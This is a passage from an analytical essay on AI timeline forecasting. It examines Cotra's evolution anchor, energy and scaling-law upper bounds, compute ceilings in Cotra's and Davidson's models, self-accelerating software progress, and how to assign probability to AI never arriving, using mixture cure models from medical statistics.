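Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Earth could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

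Erdil then reduced the estimate for four reasons. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 OOMs), real systems use far more than the minimum energy (4 to 5 OOMs), most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution (2 to 3 OOMs), and the Earth's surface is closer to 300 kelvin than 3 (2 OOMs). The result was about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The reductions add up to 10 to 13 OOMs, so they are equally consistent with billion-year totals from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

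Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum energy per FLOP with the energy that people actually use. They divide the body's energy use by the brain's computation, and from the result they derive an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Counting only the brain's energy gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. They describe their Landauer bound, 6 × 10⁴⁶, as 4 to 6 orders of magnitude higher, though their figures imply 6 or slightly more. They reason that the lower figures should still be safe maximums, because a person gets more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight produced.

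A rough check casts doubt on this. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10³³ joules, which would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at that efficiency, not 6 × 10⁴⁰. The lower figure requires counting only about one joule in three million. The bound therefore depends mainly on how much energy one excludes, and very little on how efficient brains are.

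Ahuja and Schmidt posted an unpolished draft after working on it for about ten hours a week over two months, so it would be unfair to rely on it heavily. In any case, their figure of 2 × 10⁴⁰ is less than one order of magnitude below Cotra's. The energy method also doesn't resolve Sempere's objection, because simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself.

### Whether evolution got lucky

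Suppose that intelligence evolves on only a fraction p of planets with simple nervous systems. A developer who repeats evolution should then expect to need about 10⁴¹ / p FLOP, which is 10⁴⁷ if p is one in a million. We can infer little about p from our own existence, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whatever the value of p.

Erdil's partial answer uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they are scattered at random over the habitable period T. The average gap between them, counting the time left over at the end, is:

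average gap = T / (n + 1)

With six hard steps (about Hanson's estimate) and an illustrative habitable period of five billion years, the average gap between steps is about 700 million years. The chance that a given hard step took ten million years or less is about 1%. Our ancestors separated from those of gorillas around ten million years ago. If the abilities that matter arose after that, they probably weren't a hard step and no correction is needed. Otherwise, Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil would add as many as 6 OOMs.

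This argument counts against a hard step only in the last stretch of evolution, from the first apes to humans. The 600 million years between the first neurons and the first apes were easily long enough to include one. However, birds and octopuses became fairly intelligent independently of us, which suggests that evolving intelligence from neurons wasn't a rare accident. Luck before the first neurons doesn't matter, because developers already have artificial neurons.

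Dividing by p probably overcorrects as well. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that running N searches in parallel and keeping the best result is much less effective than running one search N times as long, so a single longer search could match the luckiest of N planets with much less than N times the computation. Erdil replied that this argument doesn't settle the question if the universe is infinite, because N then has no limit.

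### A maximum from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett reached a similar maximum by starting from scaling laws rather than biology. These laws describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Some of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing.

Suppose the avoidable error is 0.001 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and a token is a word or part of one). An ideal judge reading the model's text then gains 0.001 nats of evidence per token that no human wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence, which takes about 4,600 tokens, or several pages. More training compute shrinks the error, so the judge needs a longer text. The compute estimate is the level at which the model can write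 a whole scientific paper that the judge can't tell from a human one.

A model that good could presumably do much of a scientist's work. Barnett treats the result as a maximum because a less perfect imitator might be able to do that work too. Barnett set a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP.

The close match with the evolution anchor is partly luck, given how uncertain both numbers are. Still, the two methods would fail for different reasons. Barnett's requires a scaling law to hold for about 15 orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs of the time, and human text to contain the skills that matter, while the evolution anchor depends on assumptions about worms, sunlight and the history of life.

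The central estimate, though, affects arrival dates far more than the maximum does. A commenter on Barnett's post put 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ into Davidson's model and got arrival dates from 2029 to 2044. With faster returns to software research, which the commenter thought fitted the data better, the range was 2027 to 2033.

### Why a distant maximum changes near-term odds

A maximum that no company will reach for decades can still affect the forecast for the next few years. This happens when the modeller knows little about the requirement except its limits and spreads the probability evenly over the OOMs between them. If the limits are a and b, both as powers of ten, then:

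probability that the next k OOMs are enough = k / (b − a)

If the probability is spread evenly over 20 OOMs, each OOM gets 5% and the next four together get 20%. If it is spread evenly over 40 OOMs, each gets 2.5% and the next four get 10%. Raising the maximum this far halves the near-term probability, which is the truncation effect from the previous section in reverse.

Two commenters under Karnofsky's reply debated whether this is legitimate, using the 10⁴³ figure from Yudkowsky's post instead of Cotra's 10⁴¹. The sceptic asked what would change if brute-force evolution took 10⁶⁰ operations, and thought nothing important would. The other cited the 5% and 2.5% above and said a factor of two seemed like a large change.

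The sceptic then objected to spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude. Doing so implies that if a problem is solvable with 10⁴³ operations but not with 10²³, there is a 50% chance that 10³³ would be enough. Nobody would reason this way about interstellar travel, where a weak proof that one fuel would suffice doesn't give a far weaker fuel a 50% chance of sufficing. Neural networks also aren't a less compute-intensive form of brute-force evolution, so their progress could level off well short of general intelligence, whatever the evolutionary maximum is.

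The defender replied that the even spread is only a first guess for someone who knows only the two limits. A slow algorithm is often good evidence that a problem can be solved, and reductions on the scale of going from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ operations are routine in computer science.

This seems reasonable as a first guess, but the factor of two depends on the probability being spread exactly evenly. The defender also said that an unknown number is much more likely to be between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ than between 10²⁶ and 10³¹. A modeller who agrees should give later OOMs less probability than earlier ones. If each OOM gets 10% less than the one before it, the next four get 39% of the probability with 20 OOMs of room and 35% with 40. Doubling the room then lowers their share by 4 percentage points instead of halving it.

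Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, used the even spread to argue that Cotra gave too little weight to low requirements. Kokotajlo put 85% of the probability between the compute of the time and the evolution anchor, which comes to about 5% per OOM. The lifetime anchor would then get about 25%, where Cotra gave it 5%. (The two aren't quite comparable, since Cotra's other anchors also put some probability on requirements that low.)

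Kokotajlo's calculation shows how much the disputes over the anchor could matter. For each proposed maximum, the table spreads 85% of the probability evenly between 10²⁴ FLOP and that maximum.

| Maximum (FLOP) | Basis | Probability per OOM | First five OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁴⁰ | Human energy use, Ahuja and Schmidt | 5.2% | 26% |
| 10⁴¹ | Neurons, Cotra | 5.0% | 25% |
| 10⁴⁵ | Landauer's principle, Erdil | 4.0% | 20% |
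| 10⁴⁷ | Neurons, plus 6 OOMs for luck | 3.7% | 18% |
| 10⁶⁰ | Every molecule, meanderingmoose | 2.4% | 12% |

Only the molecular simulation halves the near-term odds. The other revisions change them by at most seven percentage points, including under the even spread, the assumption most favourable to a distant maximum.

The probability for each remaining OOM also rises as compute grows and the AI doesn't arrive. With Kokotajlo's numbers, five OOMs without success rule out 25% of the original probability. Each remaining OOM below the anchor then has a probability of 5 / 75, or 6.7%, and the share outside Kokotajlo's range rises from 15% to 20% if all of it is above the anchor.

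### Bounding and pinpointing

The evolution anchor can be used in two ways, and the objections affect them differently. Cotra's model uses it to assign probability, giving 10% of the weight to a distribution centred on 10⁴¹. A commenter under Karnofsky's reply notes that this anchor alone implies roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. If accounting for the environment or luck put the anchor out of reach, the model would lose about half of that 10%, and its probability of arrival by 2100 would fall from 78% to about 73%. Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that the weight should be 3%, which would make the drop even smaller.

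Sempere's suggested updates are also small for most readers, from 0.1% to 10%. But Sempere had found the evolution anchor persuasive as an upper bound. Someone who doubts every detail of brain-sized neural networks might still accept that rerunning evolution would probably work, and might expect AI this century mainly for that reason. A maximum of 10⁴⁸ or 10⁶⁰ removes that person's main reason for expecting it.

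Karnofsky defends the second use in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agrees with most criticisms of the model, including that it "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't, and as if compute were the only serious obstacle. He concludes that compute will eventually be so plentiful that a lack of it would be a strange explanation for failure to build transformative AI. On the model's projections, developers could afford as much computation by 2100 as all animals in history performed, and they would have had 80 years to solve the other problems.

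From this, Karnofsky estimated a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 and could sympathise with anything from one third to 90%. For 2060, the estimate was 50%, with a range from 25% to 75%. The bound alone doesn't imply these numbers. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics that would mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but Karnofsky lowered it to 50% because such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

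Yudkowsky objects that evolution and human researchers use computation so differently that the total for one is no use in estimating the total for the other. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers could draw that much power. Karnofsky replies that a forecast based on power use would be worth considering if AI had improved steadily as its power use grew, and had reached insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. AI's abilities have grown with computation in roughly this way, and Karnofsky sees good reason to think people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

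The two hardly disagree on that last point. Yudkowsky thinks researchers will need far less computation than evolution did, which is consistent with 10⁴¹ being a maximum. They disagree about whether such a high maximum helps to estimate how much computation is actually needed. Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument here, because the maximum affects the estimate mainly through the assumption that probability is spread evenly below it, and a modest slope removes most of that effect. Karnofsky's use of the bound is still reasonable, because it was aimed at people who assume that transformative AI is nowhere close. Karnofsky concedes that the model gives no reason to change their minds to people who already expect it soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

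## Setting limits on how fast and how far progress can go

A modeller can limit the supply of compute as well as the amount required. A rate limit restricts how fast the supply can grow, and a ceiling restricts how large it can ever get. These two limits can give almost the same probability of AI by 2100 but very different probabilities for later dates.

In the earlier example, the median requirement is 10³³ FLOP and supply grows by 0.1 OOMs a year after 2036. Suppose one modeller halves that growth rate, and another keeps it but caps supply at 10³⁵ FLOP, which it reaches in 2066.

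| | Median | Arrival by 2100 | Arrival by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original supply | 2046 | 91% | 100% |
| Growth of 0.05 OOMs a year after 2036 | 2056 | 71% | 96% |
| Supply stops at 10³⁵ FLOP | 2046 | 69% | 69% |

Slower growth delays every date after 2036, but supply eventually meets any requirement. The ceiling doesn't delay any arrival before 2066. After that nothing arrives at all, because supply never meets the 31% of requirements above 10³⁵ FLOP:

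hidden probability of "never" = 1 − F(final supply)

Nobody entered the 31% chance of "never" into the model, and it can't be inferred from the median. If the ceiling were below 10³³ FLOP, the chance of "never" would be above 50%, so there would be no median.

A growth rate that keeps falling can also imply an upper limit on total progress. If the yearly gain starts at r OOMs and shrinks at a constant rate λ, the total gain can never exceed r / λ. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* includes a scenario in which the yearly fall in compute prices shrinks to 5% of its present size by 2200. With a present gain of about 0.12 OOMs a year, the total gain is limited to about 7 OOMs, however long the simulation runs.

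### The ceilings in Cotra's spreadsheet

Cotra capped each of the three terms that make up supply. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes all three as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then flatten out.

Both the blank template and Cotra's best-guess version cap compute at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. The starting value for 2025 is 4 × 10¹⁷, which leaves room for about 6.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement, roughly half as many as in the previous 60 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains Cotra expected over the next 20 years or so: a factor of 3 from transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 2 each from spreading research costs over more years, lower sale prices and economies of scale. These multiply to 144, or about 2.2 OOMs. The remaining 4 or so OOMs are more speculative, and Cotra called the price forecast probably the least informed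 part of the model.

Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP and assumed that GDP would grow by 3% a year. She compared this cap with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which took around 0.5% of American GDP for four years, and thought AI would be valuable enough to justify twice that.

The template sets every maximum for algorithmic progress to zero, so anyone who keeps the defaults assumes there will be none. In the best-guess version, the maximum varies by anchor and is larger for anchors with higher requirements. The last column below combines all three ceilings. One percent of American GDP was about $210 billion in 2020 and would be about $2.2 trillion in 2100. At 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, the 2100 budget would buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, before any gain from algorithms.

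| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Maximum algorithmic gain | Central requirement (FLOP) | Highest effective compute in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 10³² | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 10³³ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
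| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |

The final compute supply is only just above the median of the evolution anchor, so slightly less than half of that anchor's distribution lies beyond it. As a result, almost 5 of the anchor's 10 percentage points of probability have no date by 2100. If compute per dollar stopped at 10²² FLOP instead, supply would fall short of the median by nearly two orders of magnitude.

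The ceilings also slow growth long before 2100. If each one takes effect abruptly, algorithms for the medium-horizon anchor reach their maximum around 2040, spending reaches 1% of GDP around 2042 and compute per dollar peaks around 2078. Supply grows by 0.42 OOMs a year at first, 0.13 after 2042 and 0.01 after 2078, when only economic growth is left and one more OOM would take 78 years.

If growth is slow enough, though, the ceilings have no effect. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest training run to cost about $35 million in the mid-2020s and that cost to double every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest run would cost $17 billion in 2100, far below 1% of GDP. With their slower growth rates and Cotra's ceilings, the spreadsheet gives a probability of about 60% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 78%.

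*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects, as Hobbhahn did, that the supply inputs are single values. The ceilings are single values too, but this may matter less for them. In the worked example, the probability of "never" is 31% with a single ceiling of 10³⁵ FLOP, and 32% if the ceiling is equally likely to be 10³³, 10³⁵ or 10³⁷ FLOP. For early dates, uncertainty about the rates matters more than uncertainty about the ceilings, because supply grows from the first year and may not reach a ceiling for decades.

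### Ranges that no draw can leave

Davidson did give the supply inputs distributions, but with hard edges at the conservative and aggressive values. If c, b and a are the logarithms of the conservative value, the best guess and the aggressive value, then the value at percentile q, written as a fraction, is:

c + 2q × (b − c) for q up to 0.5

b + (2q − 1) × (a − b) for q above 0.5

The best guess is always the median, and the aggressive value is the 100th percentile. Anything beyond it has a probability of exactly zero.

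The strong correlations that Davidson built in make high values more likely to occur together, but they can't push growth past these edges. Two growth rates are both in their top tenth in 1% of runs if they are independent, and in 10% if they are perfectly correlated. However strong the correlation, their sum can't exceed the sum of the two aggressive values. Davidson's strongest correlation linked investment growth across different areas of AI, so runs with fast growth in all of them were fairly common.

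The model also caps spending on the largest training run and total spending on hardware research, each at about 1% of world GDP. In most runs of the model, AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives before training costs that much. The cap on the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use matters more. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs in 2023, but would have room for only 1 to 2 by 2030. Once companies recognise AI's economic potential, the share triples each year until it reaches its maximum. In a simplified calculation without any help from AI, effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once the share stops rising.

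### What growth turned out to be

The 2025 update of Davidson's model has effective compute growing by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with 2.5 in the original. That is 1.08 OOMs a year, well above even the faster phase of Davidson's simplified calculation. Measured in OOMs, software accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and the update used a factor of three. The rest of the difference is in physical compute, which grew by a factor of four to five a year in the update and about 1.9 in the original.

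The best guess was clearly too low, but whether 12 was outside the range of possible draws depends on the aggressive values. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months. Davidson noted that most measurements in specific domains showed a doubling every one to two years, and deliberately chose a slower best guess of 2.5 years. If the aggressive value was one year, the fast end of those measurements, no draw could have matched the growth in software.

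Removing the upper limit would hardly have helped. If the one-year doubling were instead the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution around the same best guess, the probability of a threefold yearly gain would be about 0.7%. The range was too narrow mainly because it was based on evidence that was itself too narrow. Cotra's sources had the same problem, as the passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten shows. Image classifiers needed half as much compute every 16 months, optimisation software took half as long every 13 months, and other domains ranged from 13 to 36 months. A range covering all these figures would still have excluded 7.6 months, the halving time equivalent to a threefold yearly gain. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

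Forecasts of physical compute have also been too low. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁵·³ to 10²⁶·¹. It later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3.6 times the top of the range.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 15 times a year. But the supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5 times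 a year since 2024.

Training compute has grown faster than the chip supply mostly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense because hardware and algorithms improve in the meantime. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the extra training time, compute growth would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. Developers could use more chips per run instead, but they can't increase one run's share of the world's chips indefinitely.

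Training compute also faces physical limits in the near term. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are likely to be possible by 2030, limited first by electricity and then by chip manufacturing. If training compute keeps growing from Grok 4's level at the present rate of five times a year, it will reach that figure in less than four years, around early 2029. A modeller who extends this rate to 2035 assumes that the industry will find a way past both constraints.

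It would also be a mistake to slow compute and leave software progress unchanged. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links them in a model where E is the compute used for experiments and A is algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly improvements become harder to find. When growth is steady, algorithms improve at λ / β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithms have been improving threefold, λ / β is about 0.68. If compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold a year, compute and algorithms together would grow by 0.88 OOMs a year if algorithms kept improving threefold. But when algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, it slows too, and the total eventually falls to 0.67 OOMs a year. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms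 would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of software progress. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability score, and finds that this falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, halving every two months. This rate applies to catching up with existing abilities, where later developers can learn from whoever got there first, so it would be risky to use it for the compute needed to reach a new ability. Still, the gap between 3× and 60× a year is a good reason not to set a hard upper limit just above 3×.

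### When progress speeds itself up

Some models let AI improvements speed up further improvements, and without a limit these can reach infinity at a definite date. The simplest version has a doubling time that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many take:

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

So the curve reaches infinity in five years. The starting level makes little difference to when a target is reached. A target 10 doublings away takes 3.3 years, and one 30 doublings away takes 4.8, although it requires a million times more progress. With a constant six-month doubling time, the same targets would take 5 and 15 years.

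In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised this property in the timeline curves behind AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Those curves track the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. The forecasters defended the accelerating shape by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no longest task. This is a fair defence of an infinite time horizon, which is only a feature of how people measure ability, but it doesn't establish how quickly the time per doubling should shrink, which sets the date.

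Efficiency can't become infinite, so a model of software progress needs a limit somewhere. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of research each year rises in proportion to software efficiency S. If each doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of efficiency, then:

dS/dt = k × S^(2 − 1/r)

Growth is exponential when r is 1, slows down when r is below 1, and speeds up when r is above 1. Davidson estimated r at about 1.25, which makes the exponent 1.2. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year, it becomes infinite after 1 / (0.2 × ln 3), or about 4.6 years. The table compares this with a rate limit of ten times the initial growth rate and with a ceiling of 10 orders of magnitude.

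| | Years to gain 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threefold growth | 6.3 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Self-accelerating, no limit | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Self-accelerating, with rate limit | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Self-accelerating, with ceiling | 3.4 | 4.3 | never |

The ceiling determines how far progress goes but has almost no effect on when it gets there. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the effective limit on software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the point where AI takes over AI research. In the example, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 postpones the end of the explosion by about three and a half months. A very uncertain ceiling is therefore acceptable when forecasting when superintelligence arrives, provided superintelligence is well below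 it, but not when forecasting how capable AI eventually becomes.

Forethought defines that starting point as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster. Research would speed up by less than the 900-fold increase in labour, because other inputs hold it back. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no additional machinery would make hardware research about 100 times faster and the economy about six times larger. In software research, the scarce input is compute for experiments. These bottlenecks limit the rate of progress, and the table suggests they affect dates more than the ceiling does, at least for distant milestones.

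Another uncertainty is whether r, estimated while compute was growing, still applies once compute stops growing. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured software progress may come from the growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for runaway progress. But if companies measure their algorithms every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, compute grows little between measurements and the correction is small. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question. With r at 1.25, even a modest correction could matter, since reducing r by a fifth would bring it to 1 and make progress exponential instead of runaway.

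*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 about what follows superhuman coding, keeps the rate of progress finite without an explicit ceiling. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute afterwards. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then divides by a finite speed-up that rises as AI improves. The speed-up is 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman researcher, 250 for a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for AI that is superintelligent at everything. The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, also slows the growth of compute and human labour in later years.

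The last step in the 2025 forecast would take humans a median of 95 years. At 250 to 2,000 times normal speed, it would take between 17 days and five months, and the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. But the 80% range for the human effort runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times normal speed, a million years of research takes 500 years, so at least a tenth of the probability falls after 2100. The forecast doesn't rule out superintelligence in those cases, but they count the same as "never" for any question that ends in 2100.

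## Giving probability to "never" and to "not with current methods"

The difference between a very late arrival and no arrival matters when a modeller extends the horizon, updates the forecast after a few years of waiting, or has to explain where the probability came from. A single probability for "never" can cover at least four claims.

| Claim | When AI arrives | How to model it |
|---|---|---|
| No amount of compute would be enough with the algorithms of the base year | Perhaps soon, with later algorithms | A share of the requirement distribution that has no date until algorithms change |
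| Current methods fail, but others work | Whenever researchers find the others | A second, slower route |
| A catastrophe or a lasting ban stops development | Never | A yearly chance of a permanent stop |
| AI arrives after the horizon year | In 2130, for example | The ordinary curve, continued past the horizon |

Researchers could fail to build AI with 2020 algorithms at any budget, yet succeed on a small budget with 2030 algorithms. AI is impossible only if the algorithms of every future year would also fail, and that possibility needs its own probability.

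Catastrophes and bans don't fit a fixed share well, because they compete with AI to happen first. If AI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving and a permanent stop has a yearly chance c, then roughly:

chance that AI ever arrives = h / (h + c)

Suppose h is the yearly chance that AI arrives and c is the yearly chance that something permanently prevents it. In a fast forecast, with h at 5% and c at 0.5%, AI eventually arrives in 91% of cases, which leaves 9% for "never". In a slow forecast, with h at 1% and the same c, it arrives in only 67% of cases, which leaves 33%. A temporary ban only delays arrival. Some forecasts deliberately leave out such delays. The AI Futures Project's forecast, for example, assumes that nobody slows development down.

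### The formula, and what waiting does to it

Let p be the never-mass and G(t) the probability of arrival by year t if AI ever arrives. The forecast is:

F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t)

The curve levels off at 1 − p. If p is 10%, the forecast is 45% in the year when G reaches 50%. Its median comes later, when G reaches 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. If p is 25%, the median comes when G reaches 67%.

If AI hasn't arrived by year t, the never-mass should rise:

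new p = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − G(t)))

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A never-mass of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Once half of G's probability has passed without an arrival, the odds become 1 to 4.5, or about 18%.

| Share of G that has passed | Never-mass, starting from 4% | From 10% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 13% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| 75% | 14% | 31% | 57% |
| 90% | 29% | 53% | 77% |

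Most of the change in the probability of "never" comes late. A forecaster who starts with that probability at 10%, and whose G has its median in 2045, should barely raise it by 2030 but nearly double it by 2045 if AI still hasn't arrived.

The formula uses only the fact that AI hasn't arrived, so it gives the same result after a year of stagnation as after a year of rapid progress. To include progress, the modeller multiplies the odds of "never" by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed progress if AI never arrives divided by its probability if AI eventually arrives. Suppose 10% of G has passed, and the progress in that time was three times as likely if AI eventually arrives. The wait multiplies the odds of "never" by 1.11 and the progress divides them by 3, so a 10% probability of "never" falls to about 4% even though AI hasn't arrived.

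### The same problem in medical statistics

After treatment for cancer, some patients relapse and others never do. A patient who is well after five years could belong to either group. John Boag, in a 1949 paper on estimating the proportion of patients cured by cancer therapy, modelled the two groups separately. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage followed in 1952 with a version in which a cured patient faces only the general population's risk of death. Statisticians now call these mixture cure models. If p is the cured share and S(t) is the probability that an uncured patient hasn't relapsed by time t, then:

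share without a relapse = p + (1 − p) × S(t)

This is the timeline formula upside down, with "cured" in place of "never" and S(t) equal to 1 − G(t).

Vernon Farewell's 1982 version lets a patient's characteristics affect the chance of a cure separately from the timing of a relapse. Timeline models need the same separation, because more chips bring the date forward only if the method can work.

Nobody can tell "never" from "late" with data that stop early. Suppose 40% of patients have relapsed when a study ends. The cured share could be anything from zero to 60%, because for every value in that range there is a curve S(t) that matches the observed relapses exactly and puts the remaining ones after the end of the study. A statistician can get a single answer by assuming a shape for S(t), but then the shape decides the answer. Here are two invented curves for the share of patients who have relapsed:

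| Years since treatment | Nobody cured: t / (t + 10) | Half cured: 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2t)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 32% |
| 10 | 50% | 43% |
| 50 | 83% | 50% |

The curves differ by less than two percentage points at five years, which is within the sampling error of a study with 500 patients, but by 33 percentage points at fifty years.

Doctors can follow their patients until the relapses stop and the curve stays flat. AI forecasters have one history instead of 500, and the event hasn't happened in it. The probability of "never" therefore has to come from arguments about methods and institutions. If a modeller fits it to past data, the result depends on the shape they choose for G.

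### What Cotra and Davidson chose

Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that the training requirement, with 2020 algorithms, exceeds the evolution anchor. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, partly because AI training already gets more from its compute than evolution did. A training run the size of the anchor would also be almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020, and would allow a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the largest at the time. Few experts have considered such a run, so Cotra doubted that even experts could be confident it would fail.

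That last argument also counts against giving "never" a very low probability, since nobody has much basis for confidence that the run would succeed either. It is a good argument against putting "never" at 90%, but a weaker one for choosing 10% over 30%.

The 10% also mixes two kinds of failure. Cotra suggests that the requirement might exceed the long-horizon anchor because, for example, training gets stuck in poor solutions, whatever the budget. Training could also work but need a much larger model or far more data than expected. More compute would eventually solve the second problem but might never solve the first.

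The table rescales the rest of Cotra's curve for different probabilities of "never", to show how much that choice matters. It assumes that none of the "never" probability falls before 2100.

| Never-mass | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 39% | 65% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% |

Cotra's report and spreadsheet differ slightly in how they treat the 10% over time. In the report, it is the probability of no transformative AI this century. The spreadsheet has separate cells for this probability at the start of the period, 2025, and at the end, 2100. Both are zero in the blank template, but they are 10% and 3% in the version with the superforecasters' growth rates. Those values are probably Cotra's own best guesses, because the superforecasters supplied only figures for prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

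A falling probability makes sense if someone may find a better method. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra distinguishing steady algorithmic gains from "breakthrough" progress, which turns an impossible training problem into a feasible one. If the probability falls from 10% to 3% at a constant rate over 75 years, the implied chance of a breakthrough is about 1.6% a year. On that reading, seven of the ten percentage points are assigned to dates by 2100.

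Davidson reduced the 10% to 4% when reusing Cotra's distribution in 2023. The footnote for this change gives no reason for it. In the same footnote, Davidson raises every requirement by one OOM because AGI is a more demanding target than transformative AI, so the two adjustments have opposite effects on the forecast. Davidson's framework assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling approaches within the current paradigm, and the 4% is the only explicit allowance for that assumption being wrong.

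The published *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% probability of full automation before 2100, which leaves 11% without a date. Only about 4 of those 11 points come from the never-mass. In the other 7, the requirement is within the range of the anchors, but supply grows too slowly or hits a ceiling. Treating the whole 11% as the chance that current methods fail would overstate Davidson's input almost threefold.

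### Semi-informative priors

An earlier report by Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), gives a probability to AGI being impossible by any method. It asks what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort and compute had gone into AI each year since the Dartmouth workshop launched the field in 1956, and that AGI hadn't arrived yet.

In the simplest version, every year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first year of research would have succeeded. Davidson chose a central value of 1/300 after looking at how long other ambitious technologies took. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, Davidson's standard settings imply:

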